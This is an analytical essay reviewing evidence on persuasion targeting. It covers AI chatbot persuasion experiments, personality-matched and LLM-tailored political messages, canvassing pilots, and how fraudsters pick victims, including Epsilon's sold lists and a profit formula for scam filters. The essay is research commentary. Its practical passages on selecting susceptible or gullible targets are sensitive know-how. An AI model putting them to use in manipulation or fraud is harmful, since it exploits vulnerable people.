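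Searching through subgroups can also mislead, because some will differ by chance. Several of the 59 advertising experiments produced results that look large in isolation. Coppock and colleagues point out that if journals had published only those, theorists might have invented explanations for variation that was mostly sampling error.

Conversations with AI can move people much further than an advertisement does, which leaves more room for people to differ in how far they move. Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (2025), had voters in three countries talk to a chatbot that argued for one of two leading candidates. In Canada and Poland, people assigned to chatbots on opposite sides ended up about 10 points apart on a 100-point scale of candidate preference, compared with about 3 points in the United States. Each gap combines the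 effects of two chatbots, so the effect of either one alone would be smaller.

In an exploratory analysis, the researchers used a causal forest to look for the people who moved most. This method grows many decision trees and averages them. Each tree splits people into groups whose treatment effects differ as much as possible. The researchers grew the forest on some participants and estimated the effects on others. In Canada, trust in AI was the most important of 19 characteristics, and people who trusted AI more moved further. In Poland, age was the most important, and older people moved less.

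This is weaker evidence of heterogeneity than it sounds. Lin and colleagues counted a characteristic as important if the trees relied on it more than on the average characteristic. Some characteristic will almost always pass that test, however little the effects vary, so the ranking does not measure σ. The analysis was also post hoc, and the Canadian part included only 766 people. The change in the top-ranked characteristic from trust to age could reflect a real difference between the countries or just noise.

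A simpler difference was whether people were already certain to vote. Among Americans who supported Kamala Harris but were not certain to vote, those who talked to the pro-Harris chatbot rated their chance of voting 5.2 points higher than those who talked to the pro-Trump one. Among Harris supporters who had already rated their chance at 100%, the difference was 0.5 points. For Trump supporters, the pro-Trump chatbot's advantage was 4.0 points among those who were not certain and 0.8 among those who were. This comparison was also exploratory, but the result makes sense because nobody can rise above 100%. A persuader could identify the less certain voters with one survey question and no personality data.

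Some apparent differences between people come from differences between the messages they hear. Lin and colleagues also ran an experiment on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs. Compared with control groups, strong opponents moved about 15 points towards voting yes, while strong supporters moved less than 6 points towards voting no. The opponents may have been easier to persuade, but the two groups heard opposite arguments, and the case for legalisation may have been stronger.

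*The AI's Poker Face* (2026) tested spoken conversations with language models and included a control group. The conversations shifted opinions, but the effects did not differ significantly by gender or age. With about 600 people spread over four groups, the experiment could easily have missed modest differences.

### Feeling influenced and being influenced

*LLMs can persuade only psychologically susceptible humans on societal issues* (Carrillo, Citraro and colleagues, 2026) seems to predict susceptibility far better than any of these. In its Talk2AI project, 770 Italian adults each had four weekly chats with a language model about climate change, health misinformation or anxiety about mathematics. After each chat, they rated how much it had changed their views. A random forest, which also combines many decision trees, predicted these ratings with an R² of 0.34, accounting for 34% of their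 variation. This corresponds to a correlation of about 0.58. Taking 0.58 as ρ, with σ = 4, would give a gain of 4.1 points among the top 10%, about three times the gain in the charity's better case.

But 0.58 is not ρ, because Talk2AI had no control group. Carrillo and colleagues randomly assigned people to one of four language models, but everyone discussed their topic with a model, so there are no control-group opinions to subtract from theirs. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) had a control group that chatted with ChatGPT about a neutral subject. The researchers measured persuasion as the difference in final opinions between this group and the people someone had tried to persuade.

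The Talk2AI ratings also measure how much people believed the AI had influenced them. Trust in language models was the strongest predictor of reported change, and agreeableness also predicted it. But people who trust AI may be more willing to say it changed their mind, and agreeable people may give higher ratings on almost any question of this kind. Carrillo and colleagues advise treating the ratings as a subjective sense of having been influenced more than as a measure of lasting change. When they asked people how strongly they held their original position, most stayed close to where they had started.

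Even as a measure of how well self-reports can be predicted, 0.34 may be too high. The researchers used cross-validation both to help choose the predictors and to report the result. In a more conventional regression, the measured characteristics explained 17% of the variation. Some predictors, such as the emotional tone of the model's replies, came from the conversation itself, so a persuader deciding whom to approach would not have them yet.

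When Carrillo and colleagues allowed each person in the regression to have their own typical level of reported change, the share of variation explained rose from 17% to 55%. People who said in one week that the chat had influenced them tended to say so in other weeks, for reasons the questionnaires mostly did not capture. Since each person kept the same topic and model throughout, this consistency could reflect a general openness to persuasion, or only how each person felt about their topic, such as climate change.

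### Is susceptibility a trait?

If susceptibility is a stable trait, a persuader can measure it once and use the score to choose targets for any message. If it depends mostly on the topic, the tactic or the moment, a list of people who fell for one appeal will be a poor guide to who falls for the next.

Modic, Anderson and Palomäki (2018), in *We will make you like our research*, tried to measure susceptibility as a general trait with a questionnaire. Their Susceptibility to Persuasion scale has 54 questions in ten groups, on topics such as self-control, sensation seeking, sensitivity to social pressure and attitudes to advertising. They tested it on 6,609 people recruited through the website BBC Future. Participants reported whether they had come across each of ten kinds of fraud in the past three years, how believable it had seemed, and whether they had responded or lost anything.

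The scale was fairly consistent internally, with a reliability of 0.82, so random error in the answers is not its main problem. But the overall score had a correlation of only 0.25 with how believable people found the frauds, and explained about 5% of the variation. It was worse at predicting who suffered a loss. A one-point rise in any of the ten subscores, on a roughly seven-point scale, changed the odds of a loss by at most 8%, whereas having responded to a fraudster multiplied them by about 12.

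A swindler could not send his targets the questionnaire. If he instead estimated their scores from their digital footprints, and his estimates correlated with their actual scores at 0.35, the estimates would correlate with believability at about 0.09.

The test's design and sample could have made the scale look less predictive than it is. Participants had to recall their first impression of each fraud, and they could not have fallen for a fraud they had never encountered. Three-quarters had a university degree, and many considered every scheme highly implausible, which left little variation to predict. Modic and colleagues describe the scale's role as modest, which seems right. The scale may measure a real but weak general tendency.

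Another way to look for a trait is to try several tactics on the same person and observe how they respond to each. *Heterogeneity in the effects of online persuasion* (2012) reports two experiments that did this.

In one experiment, 179 students rated science-fiction novels. Some novels came with a message that appealed to expert authority, popularity or scarcity, and others came with a neutral control message.

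On average, the appeals to authority and popularity raised the ratings. But the estimated effect of the popularity message was negative for 41% of the students, and clearly negative for 13%. Some students who responded badly to popularity still responded well to authority, so a single ranking from gullible to stubborn would have misplaced them. The 41% figure is probably too high, because each student saw only two books per tactic and the individual estimates were noisy.

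The other experiment repeated the tactics on 70 students in three sessions about a week apart. Students continued to differ in which tactics went with higher ratings, so a passing mood cannot explain the pattern. This shows that people's relative preferences among tactics last, but the experiment had no control messages, so it could not measure how far any tactic moved them. Personality questionnaires accounted for only a small part of the differences in either experiment.

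A persuasion profile is researchers' term for a record of which tactics work on a particular person. Its most obvious use is tailoring messages, but it can also help choose whom to target. For example, a shop with one fixed message about expert reviews could send it only to customers who had responded to experts before. Shops and chatbot companies have the repeated contact with the same people needed to build these profiles, unlike a stranger with a list of names.

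Circumstances can matter more than any trait measured so far. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), 123 students answered questions about physics, logic and similar subjects, then discussed five of them with GPT-4.5. The researchers told the model which answer to argue for. They randomly assigned students to a model that was right about all, half or none of the first four questions, and students learned the correct answer after each conversation.

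On the fifth question, the model always argued against the student's answer. It persuaded 95% of students who had seen it get every earlier question right, 80% of those who had seen it get half right, and 61% of those who had seen it get every one wrong. Jones and colleagues randomly assigned students to these records, so personality cannot account for the 34-point gap between the highest and lowest rates. When they withheld the correct answers in further experiments, a good record no longer made the model more persuasive.

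Students were also easier to persuade when they were less confident. The model that had always been wrong persuaded only 35% of them on the fourth question, where it contradicted an answer they had been very sure of. Minutes later, it persuaded 61% of the same students on the fifth question, which the researchers had chosen because the students were unsure of it.

How easily someone is influenced also depends on who sends the message. In Aral and Walker's Facebook experiment, women had 46% more influence over men than over other women, and people had the most influence over friends of their own age.

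The same trait can seem to make people harder to influence in one study and easier in another. Jones and colleagues found that people with a high need for cognition were the best at resisting persuasion, whereas Carrillo and colleagues found that such people reported more change in their views. The first study measured whether people gave up an answer to a physics question, and the second measured whether they said a chat about climate change had influenced them. Someone who enjoys thinking may be good at spotting a bad argument and also willing to admit that a good one had an effect. A persuader who chose targets in one setting based on findings from the other could approach the wrong people.

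A ranking by susceptibility becomes less accurate when people's susceptibility changes, just as it does when a trait is measured imprecisely. Suppose a score has a 0.2 correlation with susceptibility when the persuader computes it, and susceptibility has a 0.5 correlation with its level a month later. If the score predicts later susceptibility only through current susceptibility, its correlation with susceptibility falls to 0.1 after a month, and the charity's gain at σ = 4 falls from 1.4 points to 0.7. Change over time is less of a problem for a chatbot during a conversation, because it can ask how sure someone is and act on the answer immediately.

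## How much does targeting add to a persuasion campaign?

Most of the experiments cited on microtargeting measured tailoring, because the researchers gave every participant a message and varied only how well it suited them. The reported gains range from zero to about 70%, and much of that variation comes from differences in what the tailored message was compared with. Only a few studies are relevant to target selection, most of them from door-to-door election campaigns. Their results are promising for persuaders, but the evidence is weak.

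### Advertisements matched to personality

*Psychological Targeting as an Effective Approach to Digital Mass Persuasion* (Matz, Kosinski and colleagues, 2017) describes the best-known experiment on tailoring. The researchers ran three Facebook advertising campaigns that reached more than 3.5 million people. Facebook let advertisers choose an audience by Likes but not by personality, so the researchers used the myPersonality data to find Likes that were typical of people with extreme personality scores. To reach introverts, for example, an advertiser could target people who liked *Stargate* or computers.

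One campaign advertised a British beauty retailer only to women. Some of its advertisements suited extraverts and others suited introverts, and both groups received both kinds. A campaign for a crossword app did the same with people high and low in openness. The table shows how many people per 100,000 reached bought something or installed the app, calculated from the campaigns' totals.

| Product and audience | Advertisement written for them | Advertisement written for the opposite type |
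|---|---|---|
| Beauty products, introverts | 15.9 | 8.1 |
| Beauty products, extraverts | 14.4 | 11.4 |
| Crossword app, low openness | 956 | 415 |
| Crossword app, high openness | 478 | 537 |

Across the whole beauty campaign, women who saw a matching advertisement were 1.54 times as likely to buy as women who saw a mismatched one, though no more likely to click. Sales were rare, so this difference amounts to about five extra buyers per 100,000 women. For the crossword app, people who saw a matching advertisement were 1.31 times as likely to install it as those who saw a mismatched one.

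The usual alternative to tailoring is to show everyone the same advertisement, and here the introverts' version did better overall. If the two audiences were equal in size, showing it to everyone would have produced 13.6 buyers per 100,000, against 15.1 with matching. Matching therefore gains 11% over the better single advertisement, compared with 54% over mismatched advertisements. For the crossword app, showing everyone the low-openness advertisement would have done slightly better than matching.

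The third campaign, for a bubble-shooting game, had only one audience, which the researchers judged to be highly introverted. The company's usual advertisement began "Ready? FIRE!", and the tailored one offered a puzzle to wind down with after a hard day. The tailored version raised the installation rate from 0.32% to 0.37%. The main comparison cannot show whether it did better because it suited introverts or because it would have appealed more to anyone, but further analysis by Matz and colleagues suggests that general appeal was not the whole explanation.

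### Did the platform choose different people?

Dean Eckles, Brett Gordon and Garrett Johnson objected in a letter that people had not been randomly assigned to the advertisements. Matz and colleagues had defined the audiences, but Facebook's software selected which members of each audience saw which advertisement. Such software is designed to show each advertisement to the people most likely to respond to it. If it showed the matching version to people more inclined to buy, that version would sell more even if its wording made no difference.

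The crossword campaign gives some grounds for this worry. A coin toss would have sent the two advertisements to roughly equal numbers of people. The numbers were fairly close in the high-openness audience, at 29,277 and 27,763. Delivery was uneven in the low-openness audience, which produced the campaign's whole matching effect. There, the matching advertisement reached 18,210 people and the other only 8,926. This doesn't prove that the two groups were different sorts of people, since a difference in budgets could also produce unequal numbers.

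In their *Reply to Eckles et al*, Matz and colleagues agreed that optimisation algorithms could threaten field studies in general, but thought them unlikely to explain these results. The beauty campaign gives this view some support. Each advertisement sold better to its own audience, so Facebook could not have produced the pattern just by finding better customers for one of them. It would have had to find better customers for the introverts' version among introverts and for the extraverts' version among extraverts. That could happen if the software optimises each advertisement separately, so the objection still stands, though it explains the beauty campaign less well than the crossword one.

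Other critics, Sharp and colleagues, argued that the findings refute psychological targeting. Matz, Kosinski and colleagues (2018) reject that reading in *Reply to Sharp et al*. "Refute" is too strong for the beauty campaign, but the critics' point is easier to see for the crossword app, where one advertisement did best with both audiences.

The problem extends well beyond this study. The American Marketing Association's *Can You Trust Your Ad Data* (2025) describes research on "divergent delivery", in which a platform's A/B test sends competing advertisements to different mixes of users, so the test does not support the causal conclusions that a randomised experiment would. The article still recommends these tests to advertisers who only want to predict which version will perform best on the same platform with the same settings. Someone who wants to know whether the personality match caused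 the sale needs to assign users to the advertisements at random.

### Better ratings for matching messages

In a survey, researchers can decide for themselves who sees what. Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky (2024), in *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, showed people in Britain ten political advertisements each and asked how persuasive they were, on a scale from 1 to 5. Participants filled in a questionnaire on openness, and a language model scored each advertisement for its appeal to open people. The researchers then calculated

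mismatch = | z(person's openness) − z(advertisement's openness) |

where z is a score's distance from the average in standard deviations. Each extra standard deviation of mismatch lowered the rating by 0.07 points in one study and 0.08 in another. When ChatGPT rewrote the advertisements to suit people high or low in openness, the drop was 0.03 points. With the older GPT-3 it was 0.01, too small to distinguish from zero.

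Simchon and colleagues call these effects small, but point out that small effects add up over an electorate. They estimate that matching would persuade 2,490 more people in every 100,000 than a typical degree of mismatch would. Their calculation counts people as persuaded if their rating of the advertisement crosses the middle of the scale, whether or not they change their vote.

In a follow-up, *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*, Carrella, Simchon and colleagues (2025) tested only people from the top and bottom 30% on openness. In three studies, with 432 to 669 participants each, people again found matching advertisements more persuasive. A pop-up warning that an advertisement seemed to suit their personality made no meaningful difference. Leaving out the middle makes the match clearer but probably also makes the advantage larger than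 it would be among the public.

It is uncertain how much we can learn about persuasion from these ratings. Simchon and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which such ratings correlated with attitudes or intentions at 0.41. But Carrella and colleagues acknowledge the criticism that this kind of correlation holds between people and need not hold between messages. People who like an advertisement may also support its cause, but the advertisement with the higher rating doesn't necessarily change more minds.

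### Picking from a set of tested advertisements

A campaign with several finished advertisements can use data instead of personality theory to learn which one works on whom. Tappin, Wittenberg and colleagues (2023) tested this approach in two phases in *Quantifying the potential persuasive returns to political microtargeting*. MIT News describes both phases in *Study: Microtargeting works, just not the way people think*. In the first phase, more than 23,000 people either watched one of many video advertisements about a policy or received only basic information about it. The policies were an immigration bill and a universal basic income.

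The researchers trained a model on the results and tested it on over 5,000 new people. Some watched the advertisement the model picked for them, while others watched a random one or the one that had done best overall in the first phase. A control group again got only the basic information. Beating the best single advertisement is a much harder test than beating a mismatched message, because a competent campaign with no personal data would use that advertisement for everyone.

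Choosing each person's advertisement by a single characteristic, such as party, was up to 70% more effective than showing everyone the best advertisement. Using more characteristics, up to four in all, brought no further gain. The benefit varied a lot between the two policies and was smaller in a second experiment on a less common campaign situation. So 70% is closer to what tailoring can achieve in favourable conditions than to what a campaign should expect. A persuader could achieve that much knowing only a voter's party, without their digital footprint.

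In *Does Microtargeting Work?*, Jacobs-Harukawa used a similar design on 28 October 2020, six days before the American presidential election. In the first stage, 1,500 people each saw one of five real advertisements attacking Joe Biden, picked at random. Jacobs-Harukawa then trained a random forest to predict a person's opinion of Biden from the advertisement they saw and nine traits, including age, race, party and interest in news. In the second stage, the model predicted what each of 900 new people would think of Biden after each advertisement, and each person saw the one predicted to leave them liking him least.

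This study tests tailoring. Everyone in both stages saw an advertisement, and the model never had to choose who should not see one, so the study doesn't show that a model can find persuadable voters. Critics of microtargeting could easily cite it as evidence of that anyway.

Among 586 voters who belonged to neither party and had not yet voted, the model's choices of advertisements raised the share who disliked Biden by 8.7 percentage points compared with random choices, and lowered the share who intended to vote for him by 7.1 points. Democrats and Republicans hardly responded, and the average effect across all voters was indistinguishable from zero. According to Jacobs-Harukawa's analysis, 98% of the effect on the unaligned voters came from matching advertisements to voters better, and very little from showing the stronger advertisements more often.

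These figures are fragile. The result for voting weakens under a different statistical model (p = 0.08). The design also compares earlier survey respondents with later ones, though the stages were less than an hour apart and the two groups looked alike. Jacobs-Harukawa calculates that a 7.1-point fall among unaligned voters could have flipped Arizona, which Biden won by 0.3 points. That would require the effect to last until the vote and the Trump campaign to have been choosing its advertisements at random before.

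### Messages that GPT-4 wrote for one reader

Language models can write a new advertisement for each person, so a campaign no longer needs a stock of finished ones. *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2024) tested whether this makes messages more persuasive. Participants answered questions about themselves, and a web application inserted up to nine of their attributes into GPT-4's instructions. GPT-4 then wrote a message of about 200 words on one of four political issues. Other participants received a message GPT-4 had written without personal data, a message tailored to attributes they did not have, or no persuasive message.

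Averaged over the four issues, the tailored messages moved opinion by 4.83 percentage points and the generic ones by 6.20, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.226). Based on that p-value, tailored messages could plausibly have done anywhere from about 3.6 points worse than generic ones to 0.8 points better, which rules out a large advantage for tailoring. Each additional attribute added an estimated 0.13 points, also indistinguishable from zero.

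Hackenburg and Margetts suggest three explanations. The most persuasive argument for a policy may be the same for everyone. GPT-4 may represent particular groups' beliefs inaccurately. Or its training may have reduced each group's views to the most common one, so that a message written for Democrats addresses a stereotype that many Democrats don't recognise.

Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, reported two experiments with about 1,800 Americans each, one on immigration and one on what schools teach. GPT-4 argued against each person's opinion using a generic message, a message tailored to their background and views, or a six-turn conversation. Nearly all of these moved attitudes by 2.5 to 4 percentage points, and tailoring had no clear advantage. The experiments were large enough to detect a difference of about two points, so they could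 have missed a smaller benefit.

Argyle and colleagues also had a model summarise the main argument of every message. The arguments were much the same whether or not GPT-4 knew anything about the reader, although the presentation differed. They wanted this similarity because it separates the effect of customisation from that of argument quality. But it means the experiment provides little evidence about persuaders who make quite different arguments to different people.

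The largest test, reported by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (2025), also found that personalisation mattered little. In it, 19 language models tried to persuade 76,977 people. Two other methods mattered much more: training the models for persuasion raised their persuasiveness by up to 51%, and instructing them well raised it by up to 27%.

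Two other papers found a clearer benefit. In *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024) report that messages ChatGPT matched to people's psychological profiles were significantly more influential than non-personalised ones, in four studies with 1,788 people in total. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi and colleagues (2025) had people debate either another person or GPT-4, which sometimes received personal information about its opponent. According to Carrella and colleagues, the odds that people changed their opinion were 81.7% higher when they debated GPT-4 with this information than when they debated a human. If a human opponent would win over 30% of people, GPT-4 with this information would win over about 44%.

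The 81.7% figure overstates the effect of tailoring because it compares GPT-4 with personal data to a human, so part of the gap comes from GPT-4's skill as a debater. Without personal information, GPT-4 still did better than humans, but by much less, and this drop is the evidence for tailoring. It is the strongest contrary result, and the other experiments with GPT-4 don't give a reason to dismiss it. A debate may give a persuader more chances to use personal data than a single message does, although Argyle and colleagues' conversations also used personal data and showed no such advantage.

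### Why the results disagree

| Study | What the tailored message had to beat | Outcome | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matz and colleagues, beauty products | A message for the opposite personality | Purchases | 54% more |
| Simchon and colleagues | Messages that matched less well | Rating of the message | Slightly higher |
| Jacobs-Harukawa | A random choice from five | Dislike of Biden | 8.7 points more among unaligned voters, no average effect |
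| Tappin and colleagues | The best single advertisement | Support for a policy | Up to 70% more effective |
| Hackenburg and Margetts | A generic message by GPT-4 | Support for a policy | No advantage |
| Argyle and colleagues | A generic message by GPT-4 | Support for a policy | No clear advantage |
| *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* | A human debater | Opinion after a debate | Odds 82% higher |

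The same experiment can show that tailoring helps or hurts, depending on what the tailored messages are compared with. Hackenburg and Margetts's tailored messages moved opinion on support for NATO by 5.6 points. Messages tailored to the wrong attributes moved it by 1.0, so tailoring seems to add 4.7 points. The generic message moved it by 8.4, so tailoring seems to reduce the effect by 2.8 points. A mismatched message can put people off, so when it is the baseline, the measured benefit of tailoring includes avoiding that harm, which a generic message would also avoid.

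But the choice of baseline cannot be the whole explanation, because Tappin and colleagues used the hardest one and still found a large gain. Their model had less information about each person than GPT-4 had in Hackenburg and Margetts's experiment, but it also had data on how thousands of earlier viewers had responded to the same advertisements. GPT-4 had to predict what would appeal to, say, a religious woman of 50, with no feedback on whether its predictions were right. Response data seem to improve targeting more than extra facts about the person do.

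Such data are easier to get in commerce than in politics. David Rand, one of Tappin's co-authors, told MIT News that a platform selling products can see whether people bought them and keep improving its targeting, but reliable information about how people vote is hard to get.

Some outcomes are also easier to change than others. A reader can rate a well-matched advertisement 0.08 points higher out of politeness or taste. Changing a position on NATO is harder, and buying something costs money. The studies that relied on ratings of the message found an advantage for matching in nearly every test, which may be partly because ratings are the easiest of these outcomes to change.

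### Choosing whom to canvass

None of these experiments was designed to test target selection, but the crossword campaign gives a hint of its effect. Each column of the earlier table compares two audiences for the same advertisement. For the low-openness advertisement, 956 people per 100,000 installed the app in one audience and 537 in the other, so the rate was 78% higher in the better audience. The campaign had no comparison group that saw no advertisement, so some of these people might have installed the app anyway, though probably few. The doubts about Facebook's delivery also apply here.

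*Targeted digital voter suppression efforts likely decrease voter turnout* cites marketing research in which targeted campaigns consistently did much better than broad ones. But the two can differ in both audience and message, and likely customers may buy anyway, as US Bank's did.

Better evidence comes from election campaigns. Kalla and Broockman (2017), in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, combined 40 earlier field experiments with nine of their own. For general elections, their best guess from the earlier experiments is that contact in the last two months before the election persuades about one voter in 800. Their most optimistic estimate is one in 175. Real campaigns had chosen to contact all of these voters, so their usual targeting methods had selected people whom the messages hardly moved.

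A message can have an average effect near zero because it moves some people one way and others the opposite way. In North Carolina in 2016, canvassers left flyers attacking the Republican governor over an unpopular law on transgender people's use of bathrooms. Black voters seemed to respond as the canvassers hoped, but white voters seemed to turn against the Democratic candidate. A campaign that can tell two such groups apart can gain votes from a message with no average effect by not delivering it to the people it would push the wrong way.

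The canvassers worked for Working America, an affiliate of the AFL-CIO, the American federation of labour unions. Kalla and Broockman, who advised it without pay, describe how it looked for such groups with a pilot experiment:

1. It invited voters by post to take online surveys on many subjects, without linking the surveys to canvassing.
2. Canvassers visited the people who had taken part. Once a voter had come to the door and given their name, the canvasser delivered either the political pitch or an unrelated message, according to a random assignment.
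3. Everyone who had come to the door received another survey. Comparing the two sets of answers within a group, such as older women, gave the pitch's estimated effect on that group.
4. The organisation sent more canvassers to the groups that had responded well and stopped visiting those that had responded badly.

People who answer the door differ from people who don't. The unrelated message let the researchers compare people who answered and heard the pitch with people who answered but didn't hear it. In The Campaign Workshop's interview *7 Questions with Joshua Kalla on Political Persuasion*, Kalla compares the method to breaking down a poll into groups of voters, except that it shows whom a campaign can persuade.

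Kalla and Broockman report in *What Election Campaigns Need to Learn to Persuade Voters* that using the pilot to choose voters in one state brought an additional 5.6 votes per 100 conversations in the presidential race, or about one for every 18 conversations, compared with choosing them by polls, experience and intuition. In another state, the new targeting generated 9.3 votes per 100 conversations in a Senate race. These effects are enormous by the standards of political persuasion.

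The full paper's estimate for the retargeted canvassing in Ohio's presidential race is lower, at 2.75 percentage points, with a plausible range of 0.30 to 5.20. The larger figure may come from doubling this to 5.5, since Kalla and Broockman note that persuading an opponent's supporter takes a vote from one side and adds one to the other. The 9.3 figure is harder to reconcile with the paper's estimate for the North Carolina Senate race, which is 2.5 points, and the true effect there could easily be zero.

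Ohio's presidential race also produced the most favourable of four estimates. Canvassing after the pilots had an estimated effect of 2.75 points in Ohio's presidential race and −0.83 in its Senate race, and of −1.00 and 2.50 in North Carolina's presidential and Senate races. The four estimates average about 0.9 points, with a standard error slightly larger than that. If retargeting did nothing, there would still be about a 19% chance that at least one of four independent tests appeared significant. Kalla and Broockman warn that their exceptions may be "statistical flukes".

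The pilots were randomised, but the check on the new target lists was not. Kalla and Broockman did that check with a difference-in-differences analysis, which takes the change in opinion among people canvassers reached and subtracts the change among those they did not. This gives the effect of canvassing only if both groups' opinions would otherwise have changed by the same amount. In the last weeks of a presidential campaign, the opinions of people who are at home and willing to talk about politics may change by a different amount from everyone else's.

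### Why a pilot's gains may not travel

In an article on Good Authority, a political science website, Kalla and Broockman recommend these pilots to campaigns more strongly than the paper does. There are good reasons to expect less from the next pilot.

A pilot has to divide its sample to find the responsive groups, which makes it easier to mistake chance results for real effects. Suppose a pilot surveys 2,000 people, half of whom heard the pitch, and about half of all voters support the candidate. The standard error of the average effect is 2.2 percentage points. If the campaign splits the sample into ten groups of 200, the standard error in each is 7.1 points. Even if the pitch affects nobody, the largest of the ten estimated effects will be about 11 points on average. Asking people for their opinions before the visit, as Working America did, reduces this noise but doesn't remove it, so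 a campaign has to test its new list on voters who weren't in the pilot before trusting it.

Timing also makes targeting difficult. Canvassing in late August raised support for the Democrat in Ohio's Senate race by 5.9 points, but the effect had vanished by election day. The same canvassing closer to the election had no effect even at first. A campaign that chose its targets from the August results would have picked people who were persuadable then but might not have been closer to the election.

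The groups that respond may also be specific to one election and one message. Kalla and Broockman suggest that Ohio's voters were unusually open to an economic pitch in 2016 because Donald Trump had departed from many of his party's positions, while Hillary Clinton's campaign said little about economics. In North Carolina, Working America could act on its finding about race only because the state records voters' race, which many states do not. Some of the elections Working America studied seemed to have no persuadable groups.

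A campaign can sometimes find its targets by surveying voters. In Oregon in 2008, a group that supported abortion rights did this and sent mail only to voters who shared its view, many of whom did not know that their Republican senator was not consistently on their side. The mailing moved votes by 3.9 percentage points. Random assignment makes this stronger evidence than the Ohio result that a well-chosen audience can respond. But the group mailed nobody outside that audience, so the experiment did not measure how much targeting added. The approach is also hard to repeat, because most voters don't answer surveys and few senators differ so much from their supporters on an issue those supporters care about.

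### From tailoring to selection

Targeting may still work even though GPT-4 had poor results with tailoring, as an invented example shows. Suppose the charity has two scripts and two groups of equal size, and knows how many percentage points each script adds to the share of people who give.

| | Script A | Script B |
|---|---|---|
| Lapsed donors | 10 | 8 |
| Strangers | 2 | 1 |

Script A is better for both groups, so tailoring adds nothing. Yet calling only lapsed donors raises the average effect of script A from 6 points to 10. In symbols, if τᵢ(m) is the effect of message m on person i, the two gains are

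gain from tailoring = E[maxₘ τᵢ(m)] − maxₘ E[τᵢ(m)]

gain from selection = E[τᵢ(m) | i is chosen] − E[τᵢ(m)]

Tailoring messages helps only when people differ in which message works best on them. Selecting whom to target can help even when the same message works best on everyone, as long as it predictably moves some people more than others.

A real gain from tailoring, such as the one Tappin and colleagues found, shows that at least one message works better on some people than on others. If every message had the same effect on everyone, the same message would be best for everyone, and tailoring could not help. The message whose effect varies may not be the one a persuader wants to send.

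Argyle and colleagues' results somewhat resemble the table of scripts. When they grouped people by initial opinion, the groups sometimes differed in how much the messages moved them overall, but generally not in which message worked best. Hackenburg and Margetts found that tailored messages moved people aged 46 or over more than younger people, while five other characteristics, including education and party, made no significant difference. Testing six characteristics gives roughly a one-in-four chance that at least one will appear significant by luck.

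If tailoring fails because the available facts about people don't predict their reactions to any message, choosing an audience using those facts would work no better than choosing one at random. But GPT-4 might instead have misused informative facts or written much the same argument for everyone, and a persuader could still choose an audience well in either case. Only a trial with a control group can distinguish these explanations. The first phase of Tappin and colleagues' study had a control group, but Jacobs-Harukawa's experiment did not.

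## How do fraudsters find their victims?

Fraudsters can identify their victims by seeing who pays, whereas a campaign has to run an experiment to learn which voters it influenced. Some fraudsters buy the names of people who have paid before. Others send a message so implausible that only likely victims answer it, or let an advertising platform choose their audience.

### Names of people who have paid before

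Epsilon Data Management, one of the largest marketing companies in the world, sold lists of likely victims to fraudsters. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Marketing Company Agrees to Pay $150 Million for Facilitating Elder Fraud Schemes* (2021), the company admitted that one of its units knowingly sold data on more than 30 million people to fraudulent schemes between July 2008 and July 2017. The schemes sent letters telling people that they could pay a fee to collect a large prize they had won or to get a personal psychic service. Those who paid got nothing of value.

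Epsilon's staff passed on the names of earlier victims and also helped fraudsters find new potential victims. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Epsilon Senior Executive and Sales Manager Both Sentenced for Selling Data*, the company collected transaction records from its clients and used algorithms to search a database of 100 million American households for new "responsive buyers". Some records came from other fraudsters and some from honest clients, including charities. A person could therefore end up on a fraudster's list by paying another fraudster, donating to a charity, or resembling people who had done either.

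A response model of this kind served US Bank badly, but it suits a fraudster, whose victims would not have paid without the letter.

One client used nearly 100 of Epsilon's lists to take more than $23.7 million from more than 218,000 people, or about $109 each. The scheme defrauded more than 12,000 of them (over 5%) more than 20 times each. So for some people, having paid once is a strong sign that they will pay again. It is unclear how much the algorithms added, because neither announcement compares responses to modelled and ordinary lists.

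Epsilon settled its case through a deferred prosecution agreement, under which prosecutors hold off on a charge as long as the company keeps to the terms. In 2024 a court sentenced one of its senior executives to ten years in prison and a sales manager to four. Yuma News Now's *Justice Department files cases against marketing company and executives* mentions a similar agreement with another company, KBM Group.

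### Victims who select themselves

A fraudster without access to such data can let the victims identify themselves. Herley (2012), in *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?*, examines why emails offering a share of a fortune stuck in West Africa so often mention Nigeria, even though many people by then associated the country with this fraud. In one online collection of scam emails, 51% mentioned Nigeria and another 34% mentioned a different West African country. The scammers were already making up a story, so they could just as easily have claimed to live in Switzerland.

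Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, argues that fraudsters save time by telling a ridiculous story. Sending a million emails costs almost nothing, but every reply starts a long correspondence, and a person who becomes suspicious halfway through has wasted the fraudster's time. A ridiculous story keeps most such people from replying, so the few who do reply are unusually likely to pay.

The argument can be put as a sum. Suppose a share d of the population would pay an amount V if approached, and each approach costs C. A filter keeps a share t of the people who would pay and a share f of everyone else. The profit per head of population is then

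profit = d·t·V − [d·t + (1 − d)·f]·C

Herley uses the same calculation, but with the gain already net of costs. In an invented example, one person in 1,000 would pay $2,000 and each approach costs $20. Approaching everyone brings in an average of $2 per person and costs $20, a loss of $18. A filter that keeps half the payers and 1% of the rest brings in $1 per person in the original group and costs about $0.21, a profit of $0.79. The filter loses half the victims, but one in 21 of the people approached now pays instead of one in 1,000.

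| Cost of each approach | Profit per head, approaching everyone | Profit per head, using the filter |
|---|---|---|
| $0.10 | $1.90 | $1.00 |
| $1 | $1.00 | $0.99 |
| $20 | −$18.00 | $0.79 |
| $100 | −$98.00 | −$0.05 |

A filter has to be very good to keep half the payers and only 1% of the rest. If scores follow bell curves, it needs an AUC of 0.95.

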